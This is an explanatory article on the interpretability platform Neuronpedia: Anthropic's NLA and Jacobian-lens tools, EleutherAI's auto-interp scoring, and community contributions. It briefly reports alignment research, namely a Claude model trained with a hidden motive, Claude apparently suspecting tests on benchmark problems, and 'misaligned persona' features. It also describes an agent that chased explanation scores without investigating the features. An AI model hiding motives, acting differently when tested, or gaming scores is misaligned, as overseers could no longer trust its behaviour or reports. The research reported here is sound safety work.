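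The open-source release lacks some functions that Anthropic's researchers relied on, including the ability to type in their own sentences. In one case study, they used this to notice that a head responded to the odd one out in a list. They then tested the head on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head's attention from the country's name was stronger to the foreign city than to any of the others. They could not see this pattern clearly in the head's strongest examples. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code or accept contributions to it, according to the project page, *headvis*.

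### Natural language autoencoders

SAE features and attribution graphs take skill to interpret. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), released in May 2026, describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the model being studied, one to turn an activation into text and the other to turn the text back into an activation. The closer the reconstructed activation is to the original, the better the text scores.

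Anthropic tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. An automated investigator with NLAs, but no access to the training data that had caused the motive, found it 12–15% of the time. Without NLAs, the investigator succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions can be false. In one example from Anthropic's announcement, an NLA described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not there. Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation but doesn't directly reward accuracy, so a description can probably score well with the right topic and some invented details. Readers can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for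 recurring themes instead of trusting single statements, and tries to confirm them with other methods.

Anthropic also trained NLAs for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia put those for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B online. It added a way for other programs to use them and, at Joseph Bloom's suggestion, let users edit the model's side of a conversation before asking for a description. Lin and Chanin devoted a section of their announcement to false descriptions, which they called confabulation, and asked for reliable tests of NLAs that would be hard to game.

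### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a cheaper way to put activations into words. It came out on 6 July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the words that a model is in a position to say, even if it never says them. The method first measures how small changes at one layer affect the last layer:

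> J = average of ∂h′/∂h

> scores = U × norm(Jh)

Here h is the list of activations at the chosen layer for one token, and h′ is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative ∂h′/∂h measures how much each number in h′ changes when each number in h changes slightly. Averaging this derivative over about 1,000 prompts gives one matrix, J, for each layer. The second line applies J to a new activation, rescales the result and multiplies it by U, the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens. The lens outputs the highest-scoring tokens.

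When Claude is asked how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, the lens shows "spider" partway through Claude's layers, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, Claude answered 6 instead of 8 (*A global workspace in language models*, Anthropic, 2026). They compared this set of patterns to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available across the brain.

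Neuronpedia used Anthropic's code to prepare lenses for other models and had 36 within days. It offers the files for download on Hugging Face as *jacobian lens*. The lens can find only concepts that match a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Neuronpedia also noticed that it was easy to steer small models too hard when swapping one concept for another.

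Anthropic invited outside commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and from Nanda. Using an advance draft of the paper, Nanda and two MATS scholars, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, reproduced some of its findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda concluded that the lens was detecting something significant, whether or not it resembled a global workspace. He thought the lens was more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

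A self-described beginner got a very different result with GPT-2. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the token that the model was about to predict. The logit lens is an older method that skips J and applies U directly to a layer's activations. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium, and it did better at the remaining layer by only a single rank. It also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which it should be good at. Using more text to prepare the lens did not help.

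This doesn't refute Anthropic's findings. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, both models are tiny by current standards, and neither test looked for unspoken steps like "spider". But it shows that being able to compute a lens doesn't guarantee that the lens is informative. Other researchers have since tried to work out when and why the method works. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposed an improved version, and in October 2026 Neuronpedia announced a "Better Jacobian Lens" called J++.

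### Open models and Claude

Neuronpedia's users can run these methods on models by Google, Meta, Alibaba and others, but not on Claude. All the methods need access to a model's activations, and most also need its weights, which Anthropic doesn't release for Claude. When the circuit tracer launched, its only Claude material was a set of graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic's paper.

This was still broadly true in late 2026, though Anthropic had published more kinds of results by then. Its HeadVis demo includes some heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its J-lens paper has interactive readings from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic chose the examples and computed the results in advance for both, so outsiders can look through them but can't try a new prompt.

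As a result, they can't check some of the most important findings. Anthropic reported that NLA descriptions showed Claude suspecting a test on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Someone could look for the same pattern in Llama with Neuronpedia's demo, but the result would neither confirm nor refute the figure for Claude. Lindsey and colleagues also said that the mechanisms found in smaller models were often less "exciting" than those in Claude.

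### What each side gains

Anthropic gets a public demo of each method without running the demo itself, and other people find uses and faults that its staff might miss. Some also improve the tools. EleutherAI wrote software for training cross-layer transcoders on limited hardware, and volunteers have trained NLAs for more models. Anthropic's Fellows also benefit from work on open models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used the J-lens to study neurons in a Llama model and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

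Anthropic's research gives Neuronpedia methods that its small team would struggle to develop alone. These have mattered more since DeepMind's disappointing results with SAEs, because they give the site much to offer besides SAEs. In late 2026, the first four tools on Neuronpedia's home page were the J-lens, NLAs, Assistant Axis and the circuit tracer, all based on Anthropic's research. But Neuronpedia also does much of the work of keeping these tools running, and it depends heavily on Anthropic for new ones.

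Anthropic is also one of Neuronpedia's funders, which gives the site a reason to be lenient about Anthropic's methods. There is no public sign that it has been. Lin and Chanin warned users prominently about confabulation, and the site reported the steering problem in small models within days of the J-lens release. But Anthropic had already acknowledged the confabulation, and the steering problem is minor. The most negative test of the J-lens came from someone outside the collaboration. The amount of Anthropic's support is not public, so it is hard to judge how much Neuronpedia would lose if the relationship deteriorated.

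In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into components and fully explaining them. The team now focuses more on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and investigating why Claude has done things it shouldn't. NLAs and the J-lens suit this work, so Anthropic may well release more tools like them. Attribution graphs fit the older aim better, and their future on Neuronpedia may depend more on Hanna and other outside researchers.

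## Automatic explanations and the researchers who publish through the platform

By March 2025 Neuronpedia held more than 50 million explanations, according to Lin, and language models had written nearly all of them. Researchers call this process auto-interp, short for automated interpretability. They collect texts that activate a feature, ask a language model what the texts have in common, then test whether its answer predicts when the feature responds to other texts. Neuronpedia took its first auto-interp methods from OpenAI and EleutherAI.

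### OpenAI's method

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) introduced the automatic explanation method that Neuronpedia started with. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron was active, along with the neuron's activation at each token, and wrote a short explanation. In a test called simulation, GPT-4 then received only the explanation and some text, and guessed the activation at each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, so 1 was a perfect match and 0 was no better than chance.

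OpenAI generated and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model. Only a little over 1,000 of the explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly.

A high score was also weak evidence that an explanation was correct. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked the explanations that OpenAI's method was most confident in and found high error rates. When they altered the neurons, the model's handling of the supposed concept changed little or not at all.

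### EleutherAI's cheaper tests

Simulation is expensive because the scoring model has to predict a feature's activation for every token. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features with earlier methods would cost about $200,000. Its own open-source pipeline, now called Delphi, could do it for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Most of the saving came from asking the scoring model easier questions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, gave these estimates, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters for every method except embedding:

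| Method | What the scoring model does | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Guesses the activation at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the highlighted tokens fit the explanation | $676 |
| Detection | Judges whether a passage activates the feature at all | $588 |
| Embedding | Measures how similar a passage and the explanation are in meaning | About $50 |

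They also asked people to rate how well explanations fitted the texts. Fuzzing scores correlated most strongly with these ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59) and embedding (0.32).

When the explaining model received only the examples that activated a feature most strongly, it tended to write precise explanations that missed many of the feature's weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues got better scores by sampling examples from the feature's whole activation range.

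### The fuzz score

Neuronpedia adopted fuzzing under the name "eleuther_fuzz". For each feature, it takes ten passages from each of ten levels of activation, with the activating tokens highlighted. It adds 100 passages in which the feature is inactive and highlights random tokens in those. A language model reads the explanation and decides, for each passage, whether the highlighted tokens should activate the feature. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page gives the score as:

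> fuzz score = (TP/P + TN/N) / 2

P is the number of passages in which the feature is active, and TP is how many of those the model accepts. N is the number of passages in which the feature is inactive, and TN is how many of those the model rejects. A model that accepts every passage has TP/P = 1 and TN/N = 0, so it scores 0.5.

This score can be higher for an explanation that is too broad than for one that is too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but the model might still accept 96 of the 100 active passages and reject 98 of the 100 inactive ones, for a score of 0.97. With "'stop' after 'don't'", which is too narrow, the model might accept only 60 active passages and reject all 100 inactive ones, for a score of 0.80.

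The broad explanation scores higher because random highlighting almost never marks the word "stop". A harder test would include sentences like "the bus stop", where the word appears but the feature is inactive. EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are a weak check on explanations that are too broad.

Fuzz scores are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the texts, the random sample of passages, the model writing the explanation and the explanation's wording. Together, these choices affected scores more than the design of the SAE did. When explanations were reworded without changing their meaning, the reliability of fuzz scores was only 0.24 and 0.27 on the two models tested, on a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable. The reliability of detection scores was 0.82 and 0.93.

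But even detection scores depended heavily on which passages were sampled. The ten highest-scoring features in one random sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Average scores over many features were much steadier. So a visitor who sees one feature with a score of 0.80 and another with 0.75 has little reason to think the first has the better explanation.

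### From "citation numbers" to "say 8"

Some features are easier to explain by what the model outputs next than by the text that activates them. In June 2025 Lin described one such feature in Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia's usual method, adapted from OpenAI's, had labelled it "citation numbers", even when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the label. But in the feature's top examples, the token right after the most strongly activating one was always "8". The feature was apparently predicting an 8, and Neuronpedia's new method labelled it "say 8".

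The new method gives the language model a separate list of these next tokens and asks for a pattern. It also supplies the words the feature most promotes. These words didn't help with "say 8", but they improved the label for a feature that the old method had described as a mix of locations, political words and code. All the promoted words were cities, so the new label was "cities". The method also asks for very short labels, partly because attribution graphs have little room for text.

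Lin warned that the method might miss subtle patterns in longer passages because it uses mostly lists of tokens, though he hadn't found an example. It also relies on a feature's strongest activations, and Paulo and colleagues had found that this can make explanations too narrow.

Neuronpedia has since written other explainers for particular needs. For a model that OpenAI trained only on Python, the usual methods gave labels such as "snippets of code", which could describe nearly every part of that model. A specialised explainer gave labels like "for loop and its iterable".

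### Experts against automated methods

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne tested whether people who investigate a feature carefully with Neuronpedia's tools explain it better than a model that only reads examples. Interpretability researchers studied 27 features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using the site to read examples, try new text and steer the model. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the researchers' explanations with Delphi's and with those of an AI agent that had similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and scored both those and the researchers'.

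The post's summary gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. But the experts' figure is their detection score, while the other two are averages over three tests. The full results are:

| | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

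The experts still scored lower, but not necessarily because they understood the features less well. Delphi explained one feature as "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert noticed that the feature also responded to "thus far" and "to date", but this more complete explanation scored 59%. Another expert correctly explained that a feature predicts words about applications and scored 55%, while Delphi described the preceding text and scored 85.5%.

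Parkhamchuk and Payne took the result as weak evidence that the features limit the scores, because many can't be summed up neatly in one sentence. That may be partly right, but their examples point at least as much to problems with the scoring. Haiku seems to have had trouble applying explanations with several conditions, and the experts nearly caught up on embedding, which doesn't require Haiku to apply the explanations. Haiku may also have been better at using explanations written in its own style. Twenty-seven features from one layer are too few to separate these causes.

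The study is more informative about what happens when people optimise for these scores. The agent rarely used steering to see what a feature made the model say, because steering didn't raise its score. It once rephrased an explanation 45 times trying to gain 2%. A simple script that tried several approaches and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and Delphi.

The agent was also expensive, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. Paulo and colleagues had estimated that writing explanations for a million features would cost $200, or about a fiftieth of a cent each. Checking every feature on Neuronpedia with the agent would cost tens of millions of dollars.

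### Whether EleutherAI is a partner

Neuronpedia uses EleutherAI's code and models, and the two have also worked together directly. Paulo and colleagues released their explanations for several Gemma and Llama SAEs "in collaboration with Neuronpedia" and thanked Bloom for discussing the work. Neuronpedia also hosts a set of EleutherAI SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, and both groups took part in the 2025 joint study of attribution graphs.

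But these were separate projects, and there is no public sign of a standing agreement. EleutherAI also built its own dashboard and offered its explanations for direct download, so it didn't depend on Neuronpedia to publish them. It has been an occasional partner, and its largest contribution, the scoring method, was open for Neuronpedia to use even without a partnership.

### What happens to an outside contribution

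Lin and Bloom invited researchers to submit SAEs through a form when they relaunched the site in 2024. One release came from Andy Arditi, Bloom's former MATS peer, and his co-author Chen. They had used SAEs for seven layers each of a Llama and a Qwen model to repeat earlier research on "misaligned persona" features, which seem to make a model act like a harmful character.

In November 2025, Neuronpedia published dashboards for these SAEs, with separate sets of examples from chats and from ordinary text. It added automatic descriptions and let visitors test and steer the Llama features. Visitors can also request more descriptions. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled one Llama feature "lens", and a visitor then used OpenAI's o4-mini to generate a longer description about camera equipment.

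Each feature has a permanent link and can be embedded in other web pages. Other programs can query it through Neuronpedia's API, and anyone can download the dashboards and descriptions in bulk. The API had reached a record 100,000 calls a day by June 2025. Neuronpedia raises its usage limit free of charge for researchers who ask.

Anthropic's attribution graphs treat attention as fixed, so they don't explain why a model attends where it does. To fill this gap, OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, trained sparse replacements for the attention layers as well as the MLPs. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues added these attention features to the circuit tracer as triangles, next to the circles for transcoder features. Clicking a triangle shows which pairs of earlier features caused the model to attend from one position to another. At launch, this worked for only one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

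Francesco Zaffino's contribution required almost no work from Decode's engineers. He used the natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Gemma to describe SAE features, which could be an alternative to showing a language model dozens of example texts. An NLA takes a full set of activations as input, whereas an SAE feature is a single direction, so he altered the direction to resemble ordinary activations more closely. According to Lin and Chanin, this made the descriptions less affected by random quirks of the model. He also translated features from one model into another model's activations, so that the second model's NLA could describe them. Neuronpedia publicised his post and code in its June 2026 newsletter but did not add the method to the site.

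Stanford researchers contributed AxBench, a benchmark whose full title states its main finding: *Steering LLMs? Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*. One such baseline is asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt. Neuronpedia, which hosts many sparse autoencoders (SAEs), therefore also hosts evidence against a popular use of them. To include AxBench, it had to add a way to search for the benchmark's "concepts", an alternative to SAE features.

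### Opening the code

Lin cited AxBench as an example of a wider problem. Each collaboration added functions that everyone could use, but Decode's few engineers had to build them and check the details with the researchers. Lin hoped that making the code public would let researchers write the technical parts themselves, leaving Decode to handle the interface and servers.

Decode paused most other development for two months to prepare the code and released it on 31 March 2025. People could now run their own copies of Neuronpedia, publicly or privately, with their own models and data. Decode also released over four terabytes of data covering 11 models, including more than three billion activations. Lin expected his team to keep doing most of the work on collaborations in the near term because outsiders would find the code hard to extend.

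The early contributions were useful but small. By June 2025, outsiders had added some tests, a function for splitting text into tokens and a way to avoid downloading the same model twice. Work on the circuit tracer had delayed the team's reviews of other contributions, and Lin apologised for the backlog. Because contributions need review, they can add to the team's work at first, before they reduce it.

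By April 2026, people had made 98 copies of the code on GitHub, and 72 issues were open, according to the software index ecosyste.ms. Neither number measures how much work outsiders saved Decode, because people often copy code without contributing anything back, and Decode had planned to list its own tasks as issues.

Outsiders have probably saved Decode more work by building separate tools on top of the site. Giuseppe Birardi automated the grouping of features in attribution graphs, which people otherwise do by hand, and checked the results with Neuronpedia's measures. Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences, used a method from systems biology to find recurring patterns in the graphs. Melissa Wessel made a page for comparing two features side by side.

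AI has made tools like these much cheaper to build. Lin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that a new one often takes a few dollars and a well-written prompt. Helping people find the tools was harder, so Neuronpedia launched Interpretability Explorer, a directory of tools, papers and replications that anyone can add to.

### Community work in late 2026

In October 2026 Neuronpedia released Drift Calibrator with the MIT Media Lab. It probably grew out of an interface that Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) designed for ordinary chatbot users in *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*. A circular chart next to the conversation shows how strongly the model's activations express various behavioural traits, and a second panel tracks how the traits change from turn to turn. The researchers found that the display helped people judge how far a chatbot's behaviour had drifted. Most other tools on the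 site are for people who study models.

The November release included ICA Lens, by Sida Liu and Feijiang Han, which looks for meaningful directions without training an SAE. If you measure a model's activations along a random direction, the values roughly follow a bell curve. Along a direction that represents a concept, most values should be near zero, with a few very large ones when the concept comes up. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) therefore searches for the directions whose values look least like a bell curve.

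The method produces far fewer directions than an SAE, but they worked about as well as SAE features for classifying text. Only some closely match an SAE feature, so the two methods can find different things. Liu and Han also test their labels more strictly than fuzzing does. They write sentences that should activate a direction and matched sentences that shouldn't, and revise the label if it fails.

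According to Neuronpedia, the same release brought neurons back to the site, along with 1.3 million community explanations. That is more than 100 times as many as players submitted in the 2023 game, so language models almost certainly wrote most of them. Interest in neurons had been growing again. A month earlier, Cammarata had argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

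But neuron labels have the same weakness that "say 8" exposed in feature labels. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that helps a Llama model produce "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote a Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates didn't mention "John".

### What hosting does not certify

Results on Neuronpedia have not necessarily been confirmed, and the site sometimes warns visitors about this. In April 2026, it published a tool for exploring OpenAI's Python model, which has most of its internal connections removed to make it easier to understand. In the announcement, Neuronpedia told researchers to be cautious because the work had "not yet been fully validated".

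Most releases carry no such warning, but they haven't necessarily passed a review. Two of the oldest sets of SAEs on Neuronpedia's home page still have "Under Peer Review" where the authors' names should be, more than two years after the relaunch. The label probably kept the authors anonymous while journals or conferences considered their papers, and nobody seems to have updated it.

Independent replication would be a better check. Zach Goldfine has built software that helps AI coding agents repeat interpretability studies on other models, and Neuronpedia plans to list the results in Interpretability Explorer. He first tried to reproduce an Anthropic paper on how models represent emotions, using six open-weight models. That replication was still a draft when Neuronpedia featured the project in April 2026.
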